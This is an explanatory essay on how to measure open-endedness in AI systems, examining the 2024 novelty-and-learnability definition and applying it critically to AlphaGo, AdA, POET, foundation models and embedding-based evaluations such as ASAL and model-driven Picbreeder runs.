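# Measuring the open-endedness of AI systems

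## The 2024 definition and what it asks an evaluator to measure

Open-endedness is a system's capacity to keep producing new and interesting things indefinitely. Biological evolution is the usual example, and human technology is another. The term comes from artificial life, a field whose researchers try to reproduce the properties of living things in software. They wanted to quantify evolution's steady supply of new forms. Machine-learning researchers now apply the term to programs that invent their own tasks, opponents or designs and learn from them.

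Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) wrote in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* that the field had no commonly accepted measure of how much open-ended learning a system achieves. Existing measures tracked novelty, which can increase while ability does not. For example, an agent that trains on an endless supply of new mazes scores well but remains good only at mazes. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) called a process open-ended for an observer if, at any time, it will later produce an item that the observer considers new. They let the observer decide what "new" means, so an observer who compares screens pixel by pixel could call white noise open-ended.

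*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, mostly argues that any superhuman AI would have to be open-ended. To make that argument, it defines open-endedness precisely, in terms of prediction error. A system is open-ended for an observer if the things it produces are both novel and learnable to that observer.

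### System, artifact, observer, loss

The system produces a sequence of artifacts, X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. An artifact can be an image, a research paper, an aircraft design or a policy (an agent's rule for choosing actions). An observer sees the artifacts in order. After seeing the first t, it has a statistical model of the system, which it uses to predict a later artifact, number T. The loss ℓ(t,T) is the error of that prediction, so a high loss means the artifact surprised the observer.

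Novelty is the condition

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T: E[ℓ(t,T′)] > E[ℓ(t,T)]

where E stands for the average over whatever is random in the artifacts. In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment and pick any later artifact. Somewhere after it comes another that is harder still to predict.

Learnability is the condition

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T: E[ℓ(t′,T)] < E[ℓ(t,T)]

Here the artifact stays fixed and the history grows. Every extension of the history has to lower the expected error.

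Hughes and colleagues illustrate novelty and learnability with a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse finds the designs unpredictable and never gets better at predicting them. An alien with vast knowledge of aerospace understands them all and finds nothing new in them. A student of aerospace engineering is surprised by the designs and learns from them, so the machine is open-ended only for the student.

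Learnability is a much stricter condition than novelty. A system can satisfy novelty despite long stretches without a harder artifact, as long as one eventually appears. There is also no minimum rise in loss, so losses of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2 without reaching it, satisfy the formula. But a system fails learnability if even one artifact teaches the observer nothing about some later one, because the expected loss then stays the same instead of falling.

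### A table of losses

The numbers below are invented. Each row is an observer who has seen t artifacts, and each column is an artifact still to come.

| Artifacts seen | T = 4 | T = 5 | T = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| t = 2 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| t = 3 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

To fill in the table, an evaluator shows the observer artifact 1, asks for predictions of artifacts 4, 5 and 6, and records the answers. She does the same after artifacts 2 and 3, then scores all nine predictions once the system has produced artifacts 4 to 6. The scores rise from left to right along each row, as novelty requires, and fall from top to bottom down each column, as learnability requires. These nine cells are part of a larger triangle. A run of N artifacts has N(N−1)/2 cells, so 1,000 artifacts would require 499,500 predictions.

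Novelty is a condition on the rows, and each row gives the expected losses of an observer who has stopped learning. It doesn't require the next artifact to surprise an observer who has kept learning. If the expected loss were T/t, both novelty and learnability would hold, yet the expected loss on the very next artifact, (t+1)/t, would shrink towards 1. An evaluator who records only how surprising each artifact is when it arrives is therefore measuring something other than novelty.

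Hughes and colleagues test the definition on two televisions. The table, which again uses invented numbers, shows how each fails to meet it.

| Artifacts seen | Noisy TV, T = 4 | T = 5 | T = 6 | Switched TV, T = 4 | T = 5 | T = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| t = 2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| t = 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

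The noisy television, which shows uniform random noise, is learnable but not novel. The errors in its columns fall for a while because the observer is learning that every shade is equally likely. The errors in its rows stay flat because frame 6 is no harder to predict than frame 4. Some error always remains. If a pixel takes one of four equally likely shades and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the observer gave to the correct shade, the average loss cannot fall below ln 4, about 1.39.

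A remote control keeps switching the other television to an arbitrary new channel. Later channels may be harder to predict than earlier ones, so the values in each row can rise and the television can be novel. It isn't learnable, because past channels carry no information about the next one and the values in each column therefore don't fall.

The definition averages over the randomness in the artifacts, and Hughes and colleagues suggest approximating that average by watching identical copies of the system. In the switched case, if each copy draws its channels independently from the same fixed range, averaging makes frame 4 exactly as hard to predict as frame 6, and the rows go flat too. They can rise only if all the copies share one sequence of channels. An evaluator therefore has to decide what to randomize afresh in each rerun, and that decision can change the verdict on novelty.

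Noise causes a more serious difficulty. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four sources of prediction error: too few examples so far, randomness in what is being predicted, a model too limited to fit it, and a training process that misses the best available model. More examples reduce only the first, but all four add to the loss. Hughes and colleagues reply that taking the expectation removes the effect of randomness in principle, which works when the noise is equally strong throughout but fails when it grows.

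A system can meet the definition of open-endedness just by adding more and more noise to a constant. In one such system, artifact number T is a fixed unknown number plus random noise with mean zero and variance T. The observer predicts later artifacts with the average of those it has seen, and the loss is the squared error. After the observer has seen t artifacts, its expected loss on artifact T is T + 1/2 + 1/(2t). This always rises with T and falls with t, as the definition requires. Hughes and colleagues mention, as a practical measure, subtracting an estimate of the irreducible noise from the loss. Here that would remove the T, so the loss would no longer rise for later artifacts and the system would not count as open-ended. The subtraction therefore seems necessary in any real measurement, and it needs a good estimate of how much of the error is noise.

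### Why no finite table is enough

Both conditions must hold for all time, but any evaluation ends. A single column whose expected loss fails to fall refutes learnability, though no number of falling columns proves it. A finite table can neither prove nor refute novelty. In the first table, artifact 6 is the hardest in every row, and the definition requires a harder one later, which would lie outside the table. Flat or falling rows don't refute novelty either, because artifact 7 might be harder than all the earlier ones.

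The definition uses expected losses, but a single run gives only one draw for each cell. Suppose losses vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator estimates each cell from separate runs. The smallest gap between neighbouring cells in the first table is 0.3, so she would need about 90 runs per cell for that gap to reach twice its standard error. This is infeasible when each run is a long training job. With human observers, every rerun also needs a new person, because a previous observer can't forget the first three artifacts.

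Hughes and colleagues offer two partial remedies, one of which is a time horizon, τ. They call a system finitely open-ended for an observer if it is open-ended as long as t and T stay below τ, and infinitely open-ended if this holds for any τ, however large. They estimate a horizon of about one month for AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on simulated tasks.

The horizon over which a system is open-ended depends on the observer as well as the system. For example, a person reading increasingly complex Wikipedia articles in a well-chosen order keeps being surprised by new articles, and earlier ones help her understand later ones, until her memory fills up. Once she has forgotten what a derivative is, the article on the chain rule gets harder, and learnability fails. If the articles cover only elliptic curve cryptography, novelty fails instead, as soon as she has understood them all.

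The finite version, however, is impossible to satisfy if read literally, because the last artifact before τ still needs a later artifact that is harder to predict, and there are none within the horizon. Exempting the last artifact leaves a weak novelty condition, which requires only that the final artifact in every row be harder to predict than all the others. One odd artifact at the end of the run could then decide the result either way. An evaluator would do better to look for an upward trend across each row, which is reasonable to measure but is no longer quite the published condition.

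The other remedy relaxes learnability. Hughes and colleagues suggest requiring only that the loss is unlikely not to fall:

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T: P(ℓ(t′,T) ≥ ℓ(t,T)) < δ

With δ at 0.1 and 100 runs, an evaluator would count the runs in which the error on artifact 6 failed to drop between t = 2 and t = 3, and hope to find fewer than ten. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether δ should be constant or vary with t, t′ and T, and they suggest loosening novelty in a similar way. The relaxed condition is weaker in spirit, as they describe it, but it can fail where the original holds. If an extra artifact cuts the loss by 10 in one run out of five and raises it by 1 in the other four, the loss falls by 1.2 on average, so the original condition holds for that pair while the relaxed one fails by a wide margin. The relaxed condition makes irregular data easier to accommodate, but it still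 applies to every t and T, so the problem of checking an infinite future remains.

### Where interestingness comes in

Hughes and colleagues use the loss to capture whether an artifact is interesting, so neither formula has a separate term for it. The interesting features are those the observer has chosen to predict. Their example is a research student who follows another lab's papers. The student ignores the choice of font but attends closely to a new method that gives state-of-the-art results, so errors in predicting the font add nothing to the loss, while errors in predicting the method add a lot.

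Under the 2024 definition, the evaluator must fix the loss in advance, without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could discard the system's real artifacts, make up a sequence that it finds novel and learnable, and credit the system with the result.

The rule still leaves the evaluator many choices. Two evaluators of an image generator could both follow it and reach opposite verdicts if one commits beforehand to a loss on pixels and the other to a loss on what the pictures depict. The formula for the error also matters. If the observer's predictions are always off by 2 for artifact A, but for artifact B are exact half the time and off by 3 the other half, then A is harder to predict under absolute error (an average of 2 against 1.5) and B is harder under squared error (4.5 against 4). The evaluator also chooses the observer's background knowledge, memory and way of learning,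 and decides what counts as one artifact. Hughes and colleagues accept this dependence and answer that, once someone has fixed the observer, open-endedness becomes an objective claim that experiments can test. That seems right, but it means that a report of open-endedness has no definite meaning unless it states the observer and the loss.

Some researchers object to using a fixed measure. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, a review of the field, uses a definition in which an open-ended system keeps changing the model needed to describe it, and concludes that the tools for analysing such a system must also be open-ended. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, argue similarly that a fixed evaluator cannot score objects it was not designed to represent. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024), in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*,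 summarize a working procedure from the artificial-life researchers Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham. The analyst starts with generic measures, then adds measures specific to the system, designed around the innovations that have appeared.

Hughes and colleagues forbid that last step. Choosing the loss afterwards can make a system look better than it is, although a loss chosen beforehand can miss the most important thing the system does. An evaluator could compromise by designing the specific measure on one run and applying it only to fresh runs. This breaks the rule as written, but it stops her from tailoring the loss to chance features of the run she is scoring.

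### Three ways to get the numbers

Hughes and colleagues suggest three existing methods for practical use. An evaluator can ask people how novel and how learnable they find the artifacts, much as AI companies collect human ratings to train chatbots. She can also ask a large language model the same questions. Or she can fit an online learner to the artifacts, which is a program that updates its model after each new item. Their example is Follow-the-Regularized-Leader, which at every step picks the model that minimizes the sum of total past error and a penalty that keeps the model from changing sharply between steps.

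Only the online learner routinely fills in the table. The evaluator can save a copy after each artifact, have every copy predict all later artifacts, and start again from scratch as often as she can rerun the system. People and language models could make such predictions too, but their ratings of how novel an artifact seems don't measure prediction error, and the two can differ. The learner's losses measure only how well the learner itself predicts. It may pick up regularities in pixels that no person would notice, or miss patterns that a person follows easily. To judge open-endedness for human observers, the evaluator still has to check the learner's losses against people's predictions.

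## AlphaGo, AdA and POET as test cases

Hughes and colleagues apply their definition to existing systems and judge three of them open-ended for a human observer: AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016; AdA, the agent with the one-month horizon; and POET, a program that invents obstacle courses and trains simulated walkers to cross them. Their negative example is the foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, such as a language model. They argue for these judgments without computing a loss for any of the systems, and the experiments they draw on recorded other quantities.

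| System | Artifacts | Observer | Loss the argument implies | What experiments recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Policies from successive stages of training | Expert Go players | Error in predicting its moves or its results | Quality of professionals' own moves |
| AdA | Copies of the agent from successive stages of training | A person guessing what it can do | Error in predicting which tasks it can solve | Scores of the agent and of human players |
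| POET | Pairs of an obstacle course and an agent | A person modelling the courses | Error in predicting a course's features | Number of new courses the agents solved |

### AlphaGo and its human students

AlphaGo learned largely by playing against itself. According to Hughes and colleagues, training eventually produces policies that win with moves professionals would think very unlikely. Professionals learn from these moves, but later policies beat even players who have learned from earlier policies. AlphaGo is therefore both novel and learnable for an expert.

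The most famous such move is move 37 of the second game against Lee. Brinkmann and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, report that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. The definition calls for people's predictions of what the program does, but this estimate is AlphaGo's own prediction of human play.

Hughes and colleagues also move between two losses, one based on AlphaGo's moves and the other on who wins. A player can lose every game to AlphaGo and have predicted every loss, so losing isn't the same as prediction error. The choice of loss matters for one of their own examples, an oracle that knows the optimal strategy for Go. If the oracle predicts how often AlphaZero (a successor to AlphaGo) will win against optimal play, no AlphaZero policy is novel. But if the oracle predicts moves, it may still be surprised,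 because it can know the best move without knowing which mistake a weaker policy will make.

They also contrast the expert with an average player, who finds AlphaZero novel earlier in training. At some point AlphaZero stops being learnable for her, because its play is so unusual that she can't work out how to improve her own game by studying it.

AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games, started out playing at random, which causes a problem if the observer predicts moves. Under the logarithmic loss from the noisy television example, even a perfectly informed observer has a loss of ln 361, or about 5.9, on a random first move on a board of 361 points. The loss on move 37 would be 9.2 at a probability of 1 in 10,000, but most moves in a strong player's game are far easier to guess. The random policies would therefore almost certainly be the hardest to predict, and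 AlphaGo Zero would fail the novelty criterion unless the evaluator subtracted the irreducible noise.

On learnability, Hughes and colleagues write that people can improve their win rate against AlphaGo by learning from it, and they cite Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*. That study measured the quality of moves in games between professionals, not win rates against AlphaGo. Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves played between 1950 and 2021. For each one, they used the Go program KataGo to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move KataGo would have chosen. A move that is 3 percentage points worse than KataGo's choice scores 97.

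The scores barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee and other superhuman programs appeared. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before then, the first move to depart from all recorded sequences scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was 0.09 points.

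Memorizing the programs' moves can't explain all of this. The scores also rose among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and among moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game is in a sequence nobody has played before. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Korean Army players without access to the programs did not improve significantly, while their peers did, which suggests that the programs caused the improvement. It also cites a finding that the gains levelled off at about two percentage points in under two years. If the quality of people's moves tracks what they can still learn from the programs, this plateau counts against learnability over longer periods, because learnability requires every further artifact to help.

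A change in a player's win rate against AlphaGo would be very hard to detect anyway. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, as 5,185, and no human has exceeded 3,900. If both ratings are on the same scale, a player at 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600, and improving by 100 points would raise that to about one in 900.

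Hughes and colleagues mention researchers who used adversarial search to find strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and that even amateurs can learn. Amateurs' wins with these strategies wouldn't show that AlphaZero's own play is learnable, because amateurs learn the strategies from the adversary.

Agreement between human moves and a program's moves is closer to what the definition requires, because a player who chooses the program's move has in effect predicted it. Brinkmann and colleagues report that human agreement with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero has risen steeply since 2017, when such a program became public. This is evidence of learnability, but it comes from a program that had finished training rather than from a sequence of policies.

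### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested learning more directly in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction in the internal activations of AlphaZero's network. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves, so each position yields a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. They look for a sparse direction (one with few non-zero components) along which positions in the preferred line score at least as high as those in the inferior lines. To favour ideas that AlphaZero learned late, they start from positions where two versions of it, 75 Elo points apart, disagree about the best move.

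Schut and colleagues tested whether each candidate concept could be taught, and this eliminated 97.6% of them. The student was the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the positions exemplifying the concept. They trained it on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

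They then tested novelty by trying to rebuild each concept from two sets of basis vectors, one derived from AlphaZero's games and the other from human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's set gave the smaller error however many vectors they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the first version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) name the four grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The published scores are anonymous.

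| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% afterwards. In one puzzle before the lesson, a grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. On new puzzles for that concept, the grandmaster improved from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4. The lesson seems not to have taught another concept, which puts space ahead of material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson and missed it in another afterwards.

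This is fairly good evidence of learnability, because finding AlphaZero's move is a prediction task and the error rate fell from 75% to 53%. The grandmasters solved different puzzles before and after the lesson, but Schut and colleagues assigned the puzzles at random. The study had a small sample and no control group, though, and as they acknowledge, the lesson may simply have primed the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but with those counts the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than it looks. And since the filters had removed nearly all the candidates, the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's play people can learn.

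The study by Schut and colleagues can't show that novelty rises over training, because all the solutions came from one finished system. An evaluator could ask grandmasters to predict the moves of copies of AlphaZero saved at many successive stages of training, without showing them the answers, and check whether the grandmasters' prediction error, after subtracting noise, keeps rising. Schut and colleagues had such copies, but used them to select positions and to serve as students.

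### AdA and the one-month horizon

AdA acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world in which each task combines a landscape, a goal and a set of rules, some of which are hidden. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both may vanish and other objects appear. The agent gets several attempts at a task and has to work out the hidden rules as it goes.

The observer is a person who sees successive copies of AdA and tries to predict what the next one will be able to do. Hughes and colleagues argue that she keeps seeing new abilities, because AdA gradually handles more tasks and harder ones. They also argue that she can learn to predict these abilities, because training favours the tasks from which AdA can learn most, so its skills build up in an intelligible order. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) give this some support in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*,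 where they report that the average complexity of the training tasks rose during training, although the procedure didn't explicitly aim for that.

XLand 2.0 contains more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Hughes and colleagues give the number as 25 billion, but that is the size of the pool that Bauer and colleagues sampled for training by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. Hughes and colleagues attribute AdA's limited horizon partly to the richness of the task space. But Bauer and colleagues found that agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks outscored those trained on 200 million, so some of the limit may come from the training sample rather than the task space itself.

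Hughes and colleagues say that AdA's novelty starts to plateau after about a month of training, but that horizon is hard to trace to data. The single-agent version of AdA trained for about four weeks, after a week spent training a smaller network to guide its early learning. Bauer and colleagues say that even then it "had not reached convergence". In a separate comparison of network sizes, they mention that improvement had slowed for networks of every size. The one-month figure therefore looks more like the length of the training run than a measured limit.

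The slowdown was also in the agent's score, which doesn't measure novelty. Bauer and colleagues divide the reward on each task by the best reward of a version of AdA that they trained further on the test tasks, so scores can't rise far above 1. An agent near that limit could still surprise an observer by solving a strange task for the first time, and an agent's score could rise steadily even if the observer predicted every step.

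Bauer and colleagues recruited 100 people to play 30 hand-written tasks and recorded their scores, to check whether AdA adapts as fast as a human. They don't report asking the players to predict what AdA would do. An evaluator could use the same tasks to test such predictions, by showing people the results of several early copies of AdA and asking which tasks a later copy will solve. One of the tasks, which people can solve but AdA can't, requires using an object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so an observer who knew the training tasks might well have predicted the failure.

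### POET and the count of solved courses

POET keeps a population of obstacle courses, each paired with an agent that is learning to cross it. It creates new courses by making small random changes to existing ones. It periodically tests agents on each other's courses and replaces a course's agent if another does better.

Hughes and colleagues argue that POET's random changes keep yielding unpredictable courses, which provides novelty. Each change is small, so a course's ancestors are a good guide to its features, which provides learnability. But the definition requires every new artifact to improve the observer's predictions of all later ones, and a course may help her a lot in predicting its offspring without helping her at all in predicting a course on another branch many generations later.

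To keep its courses diverse, POET needs a measure of how much they differ. The original version compared features that its designers had chosen, such as the height of stumps and the width of gaps. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced this with PATA-EC, which compares courses by how the agents rank on them. An agent that walks with one leg raised comes last on flat ground, where its gait wastes energy, but first among tall stumps, so PATA-EC treats the two courses as different.

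The program runs every current and archived agent on a course and records the scores. It clips very low and very high scores, which show only that an agent has failed or is already competent. It then replaces the scores with ranks, rescaled from −0.5 to 0.5. The distance between two courses is the Euclidean distance between their lists of ranks, and a course's novelty is its average distance from its five nearest neighbours. Suppose five agents rank in the same order on two courses, except that the best and worst swap places. Two of the ranks then differ by 1, so the distance is √2, or about 1.4. If the rankings are identical, the distance is 0, even when one course is a staircase and the other a field of boulders.

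Wang and colleagues also introduced ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, to measure progress over a whole run. A new course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard when tested against all the agents the run has produced so far, and if an agent eventually solves it by reaching the far end with a score of at least 230.

The original POET's curve flattened after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's kept rising through all 60,000, though a little more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the original's plateau to its limited range of obstacle shapes. Enhanced POET has far more shapes available because it draws its terrain with small neural networks that can grow more complex. Wang and colleagues attribute its slowdown to harder courses taking longer to solve. They expect its curve to flatten eventually too, because a world of obstacle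 courses offers only a limited variety that a walker can cross.

ANNECS can never fall, so a rising curve shows only that POET keeps producing new solvable courses. If those courses were all equally hard for an observer to predict, the curve would still rise, but the system would fail the 2024 condition for novelty. A course counts as solved once one of POET's own agents has learned to cross it, even if an outside observer has learned nothing that helps her predict the next one.

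The agents seem to benefit from the run's history. Wang and colleagues took 15 courses that POET had solved, from early, middle and late stages of five runs, and tried to solve them without POET. They trained agents directly on each course, or on a flat version that they gradually raised to full height. With the same amount of computation, both approaches did much worse than POET on the middle and late courses. Earlier courses and agents helped with later ones, which resembles learnability if we treat the agents as the observers and failure to solve a course as the loss. This result doesn't show that the run is learnable for a human observer.

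The objection that Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette illustrate with mazes applies to ANNECS, because endless new mazes would keep raising the score. A later variant, ANNECS-OMNI, therefore counts only environments that a model also judges interesting.

### Foundation models, in 2024 and since

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the foundation models of 2024 are not open-ended for any observer who can model their training data. Developers typically train these models on a fixed dataset. Since the model learned the data, the data must be learnable, and an observer who has also learned it will find only noise in what is left, as with the noisy television.

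The argument depends on the source staying fixed. If a model's outputs are independent draws from one distribution, they don't meet the novelty criterion for any observer, even one who understands none of the training data. But changing the prompts or the model changes the distribution. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge both exceptions, noting that a model's output depends on its context and that developers periodically retrain models on new data, some of it from the models' own interactions.

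By late 2026, these exceptions have become normal practice. Developers train models on the models' own attempts at problems and run them as agents that build on their earlier results. Hughes and colleagues also cited planning tasks, where models at the time struggled to produce solutions that were both new and correct. Models have since proved long-open theorems, so that evidence is out of date. The 2024 verdict therefore no longer follows for these systems.

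Proving a famous conjecture doesn't make a model open-ended. The proof may be very surprising, but it is a single artifact, and the definition concerns a sequence. An evaluator would have to show mathematicians the model's earlier proofs and test whether these help them predict the methods of later ones. She would also have to test whether the later proofs are harder to predict for people who haven't seen the earlier ones. Finally, she would have to decide what counts as the system. If mathematicians choose the problems and keep choosing harder ones, the rise in novelty may come from them rather than the model.

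## Measuring novelty and interestingness with a model as the observer

Testing people on a long series of artifacts is slow, so researchers often use a trained model as the observer. Some measure the distance between the model's embeddings of the artifacts, and others ask the model whether an artifact is interesting. Both methods can score thousands of artifacts quickly, but neither requires the model to predict anything.

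### Distance between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers by which a trained model represents an image or text, so that similar items lie close together. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) use embeddings to look for lifelike simulations. Their method, ASAL, turns the state of a simulation into an image at successive times and embeds each image with a model such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with text from the internet. The score of frame T is

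1 − max over T′ < T of ⟨e(T), e(T′)⟩

where e(T) is the frame's embedding and the angle brackets stand for similarity, which is 1 for identical embeddings. ASAL averages over frames and searches for the simulation that differs most from its own past.

Suppose a simulation's three frames show a round blob, an oval blob and a lattice, in that order. The similarity is 0.9 between the two blobs, 0.5 between the round blob and the lattice, and 0.6 between the oval blob and the lattice. Frame 2 scores 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Frame 3 scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, because only the most similar earlier frame counts. The average is 0.25. If frame 3 had gone back to the round blob, it would have scored 0, so a simulation can't score well by alternating between two very different pictures.

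Kumar and colleagues used ASAL to search cellular automata, which are grids of cells that switch on or off depending on their neighbours. They report finding rules that are open-ended like Conway's Game of Life, the best-known cellular automaton. But the search picked these rules for their high scores, so the scores aren't independent evidence that the rules are open-ended.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that open-endedness is subjective and use the embedding as the observer. This has an advantage over comparing pixels. Two frames of white noise differ at almost every pixel, but CLIP would probably place them close together, so a noisy television would score low.

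The score has no term for learnability and uses earlier frames only to measure how different a new frame is. If the blobs and the lattice were arbitrary channels on the switched television, the score would still be 0.25, although that television isn't learnable. The score also differs from novelty in the 2024 sense because it measures distance rather than surprise. A shape that grew another arm every ten frames could keep scoring above zero long after an observer had worked out the pattern.

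In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025) extended the method to ASAL++, which adds a second model that watches a video of the simulation and proposes what it should turn into next. The program then adjusts the simulation until CLIP rates its frames as a good match for the proposal. They ran eight rounds from each of nine starting prompts, such as "a caterpillar", and compared the scores of the first and last simulations.

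When the simulation had to match only the newest proposal, the score rose by an average of 0.009 ± 0.004, from a typical level of about 0.05. It rose for seven prompts and fell for two. A t-test on the nine published changes gives a p-value of about 0.05, so the evidence for a gain is borderline. When the simulation had to match every proposal so far, the change was 0.002 ± 0.004, indistinguishable from zero.

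Baid and colleagues found that the higher-scoring variant jumped between unrelated forms from round to round, while the other produced more coherent sequences, in which a microbe formed clusters and then began to move. If that coherence helps people predict later stages, the lower-scoring variant may be more learnable.

### Models in place of Picbreeder's users

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures between 2008 and about 2016. A small neural network generated each picture by computing a colour for every point. Visitors chose the pictures they liked, the site produced mutated versions, and visitors published the results for others to breed further. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) replaced the visitors with vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, and mainly used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

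In each session, the model sees 100 images from the shared archive and either picks one to continue or starts from scratch. It then chooses parents from 15 pictures at a time. At the 20th generation it publishes one picture with a title. Other copies of the model rate published pictures from 1 to 5, and the ratings affect which pictures the model sees in later sessions. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and Earle and colleagues repeated every setting with six random seeds. They compared the results with the human archive and with runs in which every choice was random.

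Earle and colleagues used four metrics. One of them, semantic recall, measures how well the archive covers familiar objects. For each of 1,824 object names, they find the picture whose embedding is closest to the name's, then combine the results. They describe the metric as a sum of distances, but they treat higher values as better, and the published values look more like average similarities.

Visual coverage measures how spread out the pictures are. A program chooses 100 representatives, each time adding the picture farthest from those already chosen. The score is the smallest radius at which equal spheres around the representatives contain every picture. Semantic coverage is the same radius computed on captions, which Gemini 2.5 Pro writes and another model embeds. Tree balance describes the family tree of published pictures, and it is low when sessions keep branching from the same few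 ancestors.

| Who chose the pictures | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Model, default setting | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Model, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

In the default setting, the model barely beat random choice on either kind of coverage. Its archives contained dozens of minor variations on the same forms, such as foxes and fishbones. Recall separated the model from random choice more clearly, because the model's pictures more often resembled something. Random choice had the highest tree balance, so a high value alone doesn't indicate open-endedness.

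Earle and colleagues then tried to make the model's choices more varied. Replacing a quarter of its selections with random actions raised semantic coverage to 0.717 without hurting recall. Replacing three quarters gave higher visual coverage, 0.639, but recall fell to 0.084 and the pictures became less sharp. Memory had irregular effects. Without memory, the model published duplicates, and semantic coverage fell to 0.632, well below the score for random choice. With ten steps of memory, several runs produced large numbers of nearly photorealistic soda cans seen from above.

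The most successful change was giving the model personalities. A language model wrote 1,000 descriptions of character traits, and each session began with one of them. Semantic coverage then reached 0.734 (standard error 0.013), level with the human archive. However, uninterpretable, mostly grey patterns made up 10–20% of the archives with many personalities and were almost absent from the other settings. Earle and colleagues compare these patterns to adversarial images, in which a model detects things that people don't see.

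These patterns could account for the whole score. A radius of 0.734 guarantees only that the archive contains 101 pictures whose captions all lie at least that far apart. An archive of 2,000 would contain 200 to 400 of the patterns, more than the 101 needed. Recomputing the radius without the patterns would show how much they contribute.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also captioned the pictures it had selected. If it identifies a grey pattern as a terracotta pot when selecting, it may well do so again when captioning. Semantic coverage is the only one of the three embedding metrics that uses the model that selected the pictures, and the only one on which any setting beat the human archive. This is consistent with circularity, but the lead over the human archive is too small to prove anything. Earle and colleagues suggest captioning each picture several times and measuring how much the captions vary. They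 leave a study with human judges to future work.

Even with perfect captions, recall and coverage would be poor measures of open-endedness as Hughes and colleagues defined it in 2024. Their definition requires novelty and learnability, which depend on the order in which the pictures appeared, but shuffling the pictures would leave all three embedding metrics unchanged. The definition also doesn't require coverage, and Hughes and colleagues point out that a system can be novel and learnable without exploring the whole space of possibilities.

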